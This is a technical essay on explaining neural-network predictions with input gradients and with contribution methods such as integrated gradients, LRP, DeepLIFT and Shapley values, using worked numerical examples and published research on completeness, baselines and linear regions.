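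The proof counts numbers. A linear function of d pixels has d weights and a constant, which makes d + 1 numbers, but a map has only d. Different functions must therefore share a map. For example, 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 and 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 both have the gradient (6, 3). At (1, 2) the first gives 9.5 and the second gives 13, so nobody could tell from the map and the image which score is right. (Strictly speaking, counting is not enough, because one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. No map that varies continuously with the weights and the constant can do this, though, and nobody could read one that did.)

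If the map is the same throughout a region, it cannot satisfy completeness in the usual sense unless the gradient there is zero, because the score varies across the region while the sum of the map's entries stays constant.

Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions. In a network without biases, the constant is zero, and if the image and the baseline lie in the same region, the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Otherwise, one has to choose between a map that follows the network's slopes and a map that accounts for its score.

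They criticize complete methods because these can rank the inputs differently at two points in the same region, although the network's sensitivity to each input is the same at both points. This is a fault only if contributions should depend only on slopes. In a linear model, the whole input space is one region, and contributions still change from case to case because the input values change.

### Networks without biases, and networks that disregard scale

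If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every z in the first layer. Each unit stays on or off as before, so the first layer's output doubles, then the second layer's, and finally the score. In general, for any k > 0,

f(kx) = k f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives x·∇f(kx) = f(x), and setting k = 1 gives

x·∇f(x) = f(x).

If a ReLU network has no biases, gradient times input adds up to the score exactly. An all-zero input then gives a score of 0, so gradient times input is also complete against a baseline of zero. For example, without the biases −1 and 0.5, the two-unit network has a score of 12 at (1, 2). The gradient there is still (6, 3), and the products 6 × 1 and 3 × 2 add up to 12.

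This is the most favourable case for explaining a score with the gradient, but it supports using gradient times input rather than the gradient alone. The gradient still ranks x₁ above x₂ when their gradient-times-input products are equal. The removal effects remain 6 and 8, because h₂ still switches on when x₂ drops below 1. So even when gradient times input accounts for the whole score, it need not predict what happens when an input is removed.

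Some models give the same output when the input doubles, for instance because an early step divides the input by its own overall size. For these models f(kx) = f(x). The right-hand side does not depend on k, so differentiating gives

x·∇f(x) = 0.

If scaling all the inputs by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, gradient times input adds up to zero whatever the score is. For example, f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1) has a score of 0.75 and a gradient of (1/16, −3/16). Multiplying by the input gives 3/16 and −3/16, which cancel, so the products can't be used to divide the 0.75 between the two inputs. The gradient is still right about small changes, since raising x₁ raises the score, raising x₂ lowers it, and raising both in proportion does nothing.

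### How large the linear regions are

How useful the exact formula is depends on how far the input can move before leaving its region. Early research mostly counted regions. Each region has its own on/off pattern, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) notes this bound and proves that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth for suitably chosen weights.

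Networks in practice have far fewer regions than that. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, showed that adding a little noise to the weights of one such specially built network destroyed most of its regions. For networks with random weights, they proved that the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. They then trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines through a training image and the all-zero input. The count stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

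The images are still close to the boundaries between linear regions. In the same experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For a network with 192 hidden units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008.

One can compute this distance exactly for any input by dividing the absolute value of each unit's z by the length of that z's gradient and taking the smallest result. In the two-unit network at (1, 2), the ratios are 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 for h₁ and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for h₂, so the nearest boundary is about 0.71 away. Lee and colleagues computed this distance for the 10,000 MNIST test images, using an ordinary network and two others they trained to have larger regions. They also computed the smallest change to a single pixel, with the others fixed, that would reach a boundary.

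| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing the test images | Median distance to a boundary | Median safe change to any one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| Larger regions | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.053 |
| Still larger regions | 97% | 8,523 | 0.030 | 0.16 |

In the ordinary network, every test image was in a different region. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, a safe change of 0.0053 is little more than one of the 255 grey steps in a digital image. Many pixels can safely change by more, since 0.0053 is the limit for the pixel that can change least. But blacking out a white pixel changes it by 1, and covering part of an object changes many pixels at once. The exact formula does not guarantee that the gradient will predict the effects of these larger changes.

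Lee and colleagues also used special training to make the regions more than ten times wider with no loss of accuracy. In the network with the largest regions, some regions contained both 1s and 7s. The gradient is constant within a region, so a 1 and a 7 in the same region have identical saliency maps for every class score. Any difference between their scores comes entirely from their pixel values, which the maps leave out.

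Leaving a region matters less if the next one has almost the same gradient. Crossing a boundary normally switches a single unit, which may change the gradient little in a network with thousands of units. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions were redundant, meaning that their linear functions were similar to those of nearby regions.

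But small differences can add up over many crossings, and the gradient can change considerably while the predicted label stays the same. Lee and colleagues also took an 18-layer network trained on photographs and searched for changes of at most 8/256 per pixel that altered the gradient as much as possible. In the examples they show, the pattern and strength of the gradient changed noticeably. Only 42 of 1,024 altered photographs received a new label.

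Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the bound is 1,568. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, the number of regions near the training images dropped sharply late in training. Patel and Montúfar (2024) describe these experiments and report similar ones of their own in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that late in training the regions are much denser near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, than away from it.

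After long training, the formula holds over a wider area, but the gradient tends to explain less about why the score is high. Patel and Montúfar add that networks that go through this drop tend to become nearly piecewise constant. Where the score is nearly constant, the gradient is close to zero and b(x) holds almost all of the score.

### Smooth activations, attention and normalisation

Many current networks, including most large language models, do not use ReLU. A common alternative is Swish, which multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with z:

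Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z).

A network with smooth units has no sharp switches and hence no linear regions. One can still write its score as x·∇f(x) + b(x), and Srinivas and Fleuret extend their method to such networks by treating whatever the gradient leaves over as an additional bias. But this works for any differentiable function, because b(x) is defined as the remainder. In a ReLU network, the same gradient and remainder also give the score at other inputs in the same linear region. With smooth units, both generally change at every step, so the gradient is exact only for infinitely small changes.

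Another approach is to treat part of the calculation as fixed. At z = 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88 and Swish, which multiplies z by the sigmoid, is about 1.76. Treating the 0.88 as a fixed weight reproduces the output, since 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The true derivative is about 1.09, because raising z also raises the sigmoid, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18 is too high. The true derivative is better for predicting a change, however. Raising z to 2.1 raises the output by about 0.109, which matches the derivative's prediction, whereas the fixed weight predicts 0.088. In a ReLU unit, the fixed weight and the derivative are equal, either both 1 or both 0, so a single gradient can both predict small changes and reproduce the unit's output.

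Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain two more parts that cause this kind of split. An attention head averages the vectors that represent the words, using weights that depend on those vectors. A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its spread. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens to the total of gradient times input as it passes back through each part. In an attention head, the total generally changes because the gradient includes the effect of the inputs on the weights.

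Normalisation does more damage. If Var is the variance of the values entering the layer and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

total before the layer = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) × total after the layer.

With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total remains. The product x·∇f is nearly 0 because doubling the layer's inputs hardly changes its output.

Ali and colleagues restore the total by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants when they compute the gradient. They tracked the model's behaviour as they added or removed parts of the input, and in most of these tests their method gave better explanations than ordinary gradient times input and the other methods they compared. But because the attention weights are held constant, a word gets no credit for directing attention to another word. In a sentence where "not" mattered mainly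 by changing what a head attended to, the explanation would miss that part of its effect.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applied the same idea to whole language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Golden held the attention weights, the normalising factors and part of each activation function constant, then computed the derivatives of what remained. This gave one matrix for each input word or word fragment. Multiplying each matrix by its input vector and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, which the ordinary derivatives did not do.

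This is much weaker than linearity in a ReLU network, despite the word "locally" in the title. Golden states that the matrices reproduce the output only at the input for which he computed them, not at nearby inputs. They are also not the model's true derivatives, so they do not give its sensitivity to small changes.

Different sets of matrices can also reproduce the same output. For example, freezing x₁ in f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) gives a linear function with all its weight on x₂, while freezing x₂ puts all the weight on x₁. Both functions give the correct output of 1. Llama's activation function likewise multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden freezes the first and lets the second vary. Freezing the second instead, along with the sigmoid inside the first, would reproduce the same output with different matrices, and could attribute that output to different words.

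## The case for explaining a score by contributions

Within a linear region, the gradient predicts exactly how the score changes, but even there it doesn't give the score or show which parts of the input produced it. Researchers who think an explanation must account for the score therefore divide it among the inputs, assigning each pixel or word the amount it added or subtracted.

### What makes an image a car

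The best-known argument for explaining a score by contributions is Montavon and colleagues' distinction between what makes an image more or less like a car and what makes it a car. Samek, Binder and colleagues had already argued in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that partial derivatives do not, strictly speaking, explain a decision, because an explanation should identify the evidence in the image for a car.

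Suppose a photograph shows a car with one headlight in shadow. Brightening the headlight might raise the score faster than any other change, so the gradient would be large there. But the network may have recognised the car by its wheels, windows and outline, where the gradient is small if slight changes make little difference to the score. Samek and colleagues likewise expect gradient maps to pick out details that would make a given car look more or less typical, and to miss most of the features that together make up a car.

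The argument also has a formal side. A common kind of sensitivity map scores each input by its squared derivative, R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)², and these scores add up to

R₁ + … + R_d = ‖∇f(x)‖²,

the squared length of the gradient. The length of the gradient is the slope of the score in its steepest direction, so the map divides up a measure of steepness. In the linear example from the start, with f = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 3x₃ at (0.1, 50, 0), the squared derivatives are 4, 0.01 and 9. They sum to 13.01, and 69% of that belongs to x₃, which is zero. The contributions are 0.2, 5 and 0, and they sum to the score of 5.2.

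Whether this disqualifies the gradient as an explanation depends on how "explanation" is defined. Montavon and colleagues define it as the collection of features that "have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". The gradient almost automatically fails to meet that definition. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the label can reject the definition, but the numbers on a sensitivity map are still not shares of the score.

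Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a more vivid example, a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to reveal more of the bird would probably raise the score for "rooster". They therefore say that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, although flowers are no evidence of a rooster, while a map of contributions would highlight the red comb and wattle. But replacing flowers with a bird is a large, coordinated change to many pixels, and the gradient measures only the effect of slight changes. Whether the gradient is large on the flowers depends on the network.

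A contribution method can identify evidence against a prediction. In one example, a network correctly classified a message as medical, and the method marked "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as words that counted against this label. The sensitivity map could not distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it because it used only the sizes of the derivatives. Restoring the signs would not be enough, since the sign of a derivative shows which way to change an input to raise the score, not whether its present value adds to the score. For example, an input of −1 with a weight of −3 adds 3 to the score, although its derivative is negative.

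### Making the parts add up

Contribution methods aim for completeness. If a_i is the contribution of input i and x′ is the baseline, then

a₁ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), describes completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive. Completeness matters more when people use the score as a number, such as to set insurance premiums, than when they only need the top label. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness makes the size and sign of a contribution meaningful. A contribution of −0.3 subtracts 0.3 from the score.

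Complete contributions can also be added up over groups of inputs. Montavon and colleagues mention a study that compared the total inside the box around an object with the total outside it, to measure how much a model relied on context. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of a network's score and all other pairs −3%. Adding up partial derivatives over a region instead gives the rate at which the score would change if every value in the region rose equally.

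One way to get contributions is to use a Taylor expansion, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but to expand the score around a different point. In what Montavon and colleagues call simple Taylor decomposition, that point is a root x̃, an input at which the score is zero. The contribution of each input is its derivative at the root times its distance from the root:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i).

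These contributions add up to the score only if the higher-order terms of the expansion vanish. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the root (1, 0) has derivatives (0, 1) and gives contributions of 0 and 1, which add up to the score of 1. At the root (0, 0), both derivatives are zero, so both contributions are zero and the whole score comes from the higher-order terms. In a ReLU network without biases, a root close to the all-zero input lies in the same linear region as the image, and the method reduces to gradient times input.

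Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units below it, in proportion to their weighted inputs to it. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received weighted inputs of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where the amount flowing into each junction equals the amount flowing out.

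The proportions become unstable when the weighted inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, the same unit would pass back 240 and −232. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, but this loses some relevance. With ε = 0.1, the unit passes back 120 and −116, which sum to 4 instead of the original 8. Another version of LRP preserves the total by distributing relevance among the positive and negative inputs separately.

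Biases can also take a share of the relevance. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, LRP with ε is equivalent to gradient times input when ε is negligible. Its pixel scores therefore differ from the total by the constant b(x) that gradient times input leaves out. One common form of LRP is thus the gradient multiplied by the image, although Samek and colleagues present LRP as a method that works without gradients.

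Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

At each point on the line, the score changes at the rate Σ(x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete for any network with a gradient almost everywhere. In practice, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise users to check the total.

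*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a related method that needs only one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a reference input, then divides each unit's change in output among the changes in the units that feed it.

### Slopes and amounts

Ancona and colleagues showed that these methods all multiply an input, or its distance from the baseline, by a slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input itself. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The removal effect of a single input uses the average slope as that input alone goes from zero to its actual value.

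People often multiplied the gradient by the input because it made the maps sharper, though some of that sharpness may have come from the original picture. Ancona and colleagues offer a better reason, which is that multiplying a slope by a distance gives an amount. This amount is a global attribution, the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. They call the slope alone a local attribution, and one needs it to construct an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to the input that makes a classifier go wrong.

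Ancona and colleagues also write that local and global attributions converge when the model is linear. This is hard to reconcile with their example of the two investments, where the model is linear but local and global attributions rank the investments in opposite orders. They prove the narrower claim that all the global methods they compare agree with one another in a linear model.

The distinction is familiar from ordinary regression. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that practitioners inspect a linear model's coefficients to judge importance. A few months later, they wrote that practitioners debug predictions by inspecting the coefficients multiplied by the feature values. These products account for one prediction rather than the model in general, which the coefficients describe.

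### When the score has levelled off

The gradient has most trouble accounting for a score when the score has stopped rising. Let

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at the input (1, 1). The ReLU receives −1 and is off, so the score is 1 and both derivatives are 0. At the baseline (0, 0) the score is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network like this to show that removing inputs one at a time can fail as well.

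| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect, one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Either input alone is enough for a score of 1, so removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the score to 0. The zeros in the first row are correct, because no small change to the inputs affects the score. But the score is 1 rather than 0 because of these inputs, and only the last two rows reflect that. Integrated gradients gives nonzero values because both slopes are 1 along the first half of the line from the baseline.

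Sundararajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to normal. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most it did so at about a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before softmax levelled off too, so softmax was not the only cause. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well.

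A flat curve shows that the gradient-times-input products add up to almost zero. This can happen because the individual derivatives are small, but also because large products cancel. For one photograph, of a camera, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average size of the pixel gradients, which was nearly zero close to normal brightness. However, these were gradients of the probability rather than of the class score.

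Contributions do not predict the effect of every removal either. In the example, integrated gradients gives x₁ half the score, but removing x₁ alone does not lower the score. Ancona and colleagues defined a test for this called sensitivity-n. A method passes for a given n if the contributions of any n inputs add up to the drop in score from removing those inputs together. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of inputs. They proved that none of the methods they compared passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs interact.

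In one set of experiments, the effects of removing single pixels best predicted the effect of removing a few together, but the predictions became less accurate as more were removed. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effects of larger groups. The contributions in a complete map therefore add up to the whole score, but they only partly show how removing some of the inputs would change it.

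### Compared with what?

One objection is that contributions depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 1/2 to each input. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline to (1, 0), the method assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. They regard both results as valid, each as a comparison with its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they always implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Shrikumar and colleagues go further and treat the gradient's lack of a reference as a limitation, since the gradient describes the model's behaviour only at one point. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. Their reference for handwritten digits is a blank background, and for DNA it is either the typical frequencies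 of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence under study.

This reply is convincing when the question contains a comparison, as with the climate network that estimated how much warmer 2022 was than 1850–1880. It is less convincing for "what makes this image a car?", which has no comparison image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the whole score and readers can interpret them without referring to the baseline. But the baseline still affects how the score is divided, as the example of the black camera showed.

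A score near zero is not enough to make an image a suitable baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If this photograph were the baseline for an elephant picture, the explanation would contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, but both a black image and random noise meet this requirement. They prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a matter of presentation.

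### Many ways to divide one score

Even with a fixed baseline, many methods satisfy completeness, because it is a single equation and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values to assign. For example, a method that gave the whole score to the top left pixel and nothing to the others would be complete.

Reasonable methods can also assign different contributions to the same inputs. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The score rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients credits all of it to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages their effects. In either order, the minimum stays at 0 until the second input is added, so the second input gets all the credit. Each input is second in one of the two orders and therefore receives 0.5.

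Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues found that the basic version of DeepLIFT also gives all the credit to the smaller input. They considered this a defect because it hides that both inputs matter, and they added another rule to correct it. Contribution theorists therefore disagree even about a function of two variables whose behaviour they understand completely.

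Sundararajan and colleagues try to narrow the choice with further requirements. An input on which the function does not depend should get zero. If one network is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Two networks that give the same output for every input should also have the same contributions. DeepLIFT does not meet this last requirement, as two small networks from their paper show:

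f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The outputs of f and g are always equal, and at (3, 1) both are 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Both pairs add up to 1, and they differ only because the same function is written in two ways. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that these requirements lead to methods that integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But averages over several paths can also meet all the requirements. The Shapley value is such an average, so the disagreement about the minimum remains.

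Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which requirements one prefers. They cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a certain small set of reasonable requirements. This answers the objection that the methods contradict each other, but it weakens the original argument, because the question "what makes this image a car?" seemed to have one answer but now has a different one for each choice of baseline and rule.

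### Contributions that cancel noise

A contribution may also be real without being evidence about the world. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a simple case. Let the true class z be 1 or −1, and let η be noise unrelated to the class. The model receives x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, and computes

f = x₁ − x₂ = z,

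which is always right. If z = 1 and η = 2, the input is (3, 2). With a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2. If the noise is 20 instead, the contributions are 21 and −20, although the score is still 1. Yet x₂ contains only noise, and a classifier that saw nothing else could do no better than guess.

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, which has no association with the target but improves the prediction by letting the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and age then receives a contribution. A doctor who saw this might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease, or reject a sound model for using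 an irrelevant variable.

This objection also applies to the gradient, which is (1, −1) here and so gives x₂ as much weight as x₁. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and the Shapley value among the methods that credit suppressors. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) similarly argues that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the noise they have to cancel, and need not match the direction of the signal.

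The defence is that contributions are supposed to describe the model. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the aim is to understand a network's input-output behaviour. By that standard −2 is the right answer, because the model would output 3 if x₂ were zero. Showing that a model uses poor evidence can also be valuable. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, the same researchers found that the word "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, which exposed a faulty association the network had learned.

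x₂ does carry evidence once x₁ is known, because it then determines the class. If x₁ is 3, for example, the class must be 1 when x₂ is 2 and −1 when x₂ is 4. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges this conditional link but argues that such features need a different interpretation from features that are associated with the target on their own.

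A contribution map doesn't show which interpretation applies. Sundararajan and colleagues mapped contributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and in one map the edges of lesions had positive contributions and their interiors negative ones. A doctor should not infer that the inside of a lesion is a sign of a healthy eye. Sundararajan and colleagues interpret this as the network focusing on the boundary. If it does so by comparing the two sides, the negative values may just come from the subtraction, as with x₂.

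Separating signal from noise requires data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues discuss a method that scores each input of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output across many cases. In the example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which satisfies the objection. But these scores are the same for every case and do not add up to any particular prediction, so they cannot show how the model got from an input of (3, 2) to a score of 1. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, how often suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

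## The case for reading the gradient only as an answer about change

A contribution depends on a baseline and a rule for dividing the score, and the model and input don't determine which to use. The input gradient requires neither choice. For a given model, output and input, there is only one gradient (except at the rare points where a ReLU unit's input is exactly zero), and it correctly gives the output's response to very small changes. On this view, the mistake is to interpret that sensitivity as importance or evidence.

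### Sensitivity under another name

In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) square each partial derivative at one input and rescale the squares to add up to 100. They accurately describe the results as the percentage of the model's sensitivity at that input due to each variable. Within a few lines, they also recommend these percentages to anyone who wants to understand the main factors behind a prediction. But as the earlier linear example showed, squared derivatives can give the largest share to a variable that added nothing to the score.

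The distinction matters in lending. Horel and colleagues mention that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to be able to explain why they rejected an application. A rejected applicant might ask what counted against them, or what to change before applying again. The gradient can help with the second question, as long as the change is small.

Contributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that completeness, the requirement that contributions add up to the model's output, leads to a contradiction without a baseline. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so each contribution should be zero, yet the contributions would have to add up to 5. The model's gradient is also zero everywhere, but this isn't a contradiction because sensitivities don't have to add up to the output.

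### Attribution methods as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) formalise the idea that each explanation method answers its own question. They treat an explanation as a linear function g that approximates the model f near an input x. Each method is defined by a neighbourhood, which is the set of changes to x that the approximation should cover, and a loss, which measures its error. They show that eight common methods fit this description.

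For the plain gradient, add random noise ξ to the input and look for the weights w that best match the model's slopes, by minimising the average of

‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖².

The mean minimises an average squared distance, so the best w is the average of ∇f(x + ξ). With noise of a fixed size, this is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient, ∇f(x). For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the changes instead scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and the slopes are taken with respect to the scale of each value. By the chain rule, the best weight is then x_i times the average derivative with respect to x_i along the straight line from zero to the input.

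| Method | Changes it covers | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Added noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Scaling the input by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling the input by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Removal of one input at a time | Setting one value to zero | Drops in output |
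| LIME and KernelSHAP | Setting random groups of values to zero | Outputs |

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP weights the copies so that the result estimates Shapley values. The eighth method, C-LIME, uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but fits a linear model to the outputs.

The usual saliency map shows absolute values, which discards the signs of the gradient. For f = 2x₁ − 3x₂, the absolute values are 2 and 3, which are the weights of a different function, 2x₁ + 3x₂. Han and colleagues exclude such maps because a linear function can fit the absolute slopes perfectly without equaling the model. Their account therefore supports the signed gradient as a description of small changes, but not the absolute-value map that most people look at.

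They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over the model's entire input space. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of an input x, its worst error is at least d in some other neighbourhood of x. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and take the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood.

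For example, suppose we explain f = x² at x = 1, where x ranges from 0 to 2. The tangent, 2x − 1, is almost perfect near 1 but off by 1 at both ends of the range. The best single line for the whole range, 2x − 0.5, is never off by more than 0.5, but it is off by that much at x = 1. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't rank the methods or guarantee that anyone would care about the neighbourhood where an explanation fails. But it does mean that, for a nonlinear model, we can't say which explanation is best until we specify which changes matter.

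In an experiment by Han and colleagues, which explanation method did best depended on how they tested it. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest. The less the prediction moved, the better the explanation had picked out unimportant features. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and one-at-a-time removal did best when they set those features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead. A linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well as the network, so the network may have been close to linear and the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

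Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but methods that approximate the model over different changes to the input should often disagree even when each is accurate.

Han and colleagues do, however, recommend choosing methods that return the model's own weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, while integrated gradients and the removal methods return each weight times its input value. Someone who thinks an explanation should report contributions has no reason to accept the test, because it assumes that an explanation should consist of slopes. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to the loss would let integrated gradients pass. But that change drops the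 multiplication by the input, so the results would no longer be contributions.

### What contributions leave open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues formalize the difference between slopes and contributions. They consider someone who sees only the attributions for one input and must decide between two claims about how the model behaves nearby, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. They prove that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, can do no better at this than random guessing. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. The result also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

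Three functions of one input show how this can happen. Each has a score of 1 at x = 1, and the baseline is zero.

| Function | Slope at x = 1 | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| A: x | 1 | 1 |
| B: 2.5x − 7.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −5 | 1 |
| C: 0.8 + ReLU(x − 0.8) | 1 | 0.2 |

With only one input, completeness requires that input's contribution to equal the score at x minus the score at the baseline. This difference is 1 for both A and B, but raising x slightly raises A and lowers B. Someone who sees only the contribution can't tell the two functions apart. If they say "the score rises" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so their average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

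The argument extends to many inputs through models that sum a separate function of each input, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For these models, integrated gradients and SHAP give input j the amount f_j(x_j) − f_j(b_j), where b_j is its baseline value. We can choose any behaviour for f_j near x_j and then bend the function farther away so that this difference takes any value. Every contribution is therefore compatible with either local behaviour. The model class must be rich enough to let f_j bend between the input and the baseline. The construction fails for purely linear models because the contribution and the distance from the baseline together determine the slope.

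The theorem establishes what can happen, but not how often trained networks resemble B. It does rule out a common inference. Even if income contributed +1 to an applicant's credit score, a little more income might not raise the score further.

The gradient distinguishes A from B immediately, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes. That guarantee may be of little use if the changes of interest are larger, and in their experiments on images, conclusions drawn from the plain gradient were close to chance. They also analyse the direct alternative of making the changes and running the model on the results. Once the user has defined the task, they find, repeated runs of the model can outperform complex attribution methods. This is slower than a single backward pass, but it tests the changes the user cares about.

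A defender of contributions can reply that the theorem tests them on a question they were never meant to answer. Functions A and C have the same slope at x = 1, but x added 1 to the score in A and only 0.2 in C, so inferring contributions from slopes would also be guessing. Ancona and colleagues had already separated the two questions with their investment example. The theorem gives a reason to keep them separate, but it doesn't show that the gradient is the better explanation of a score.

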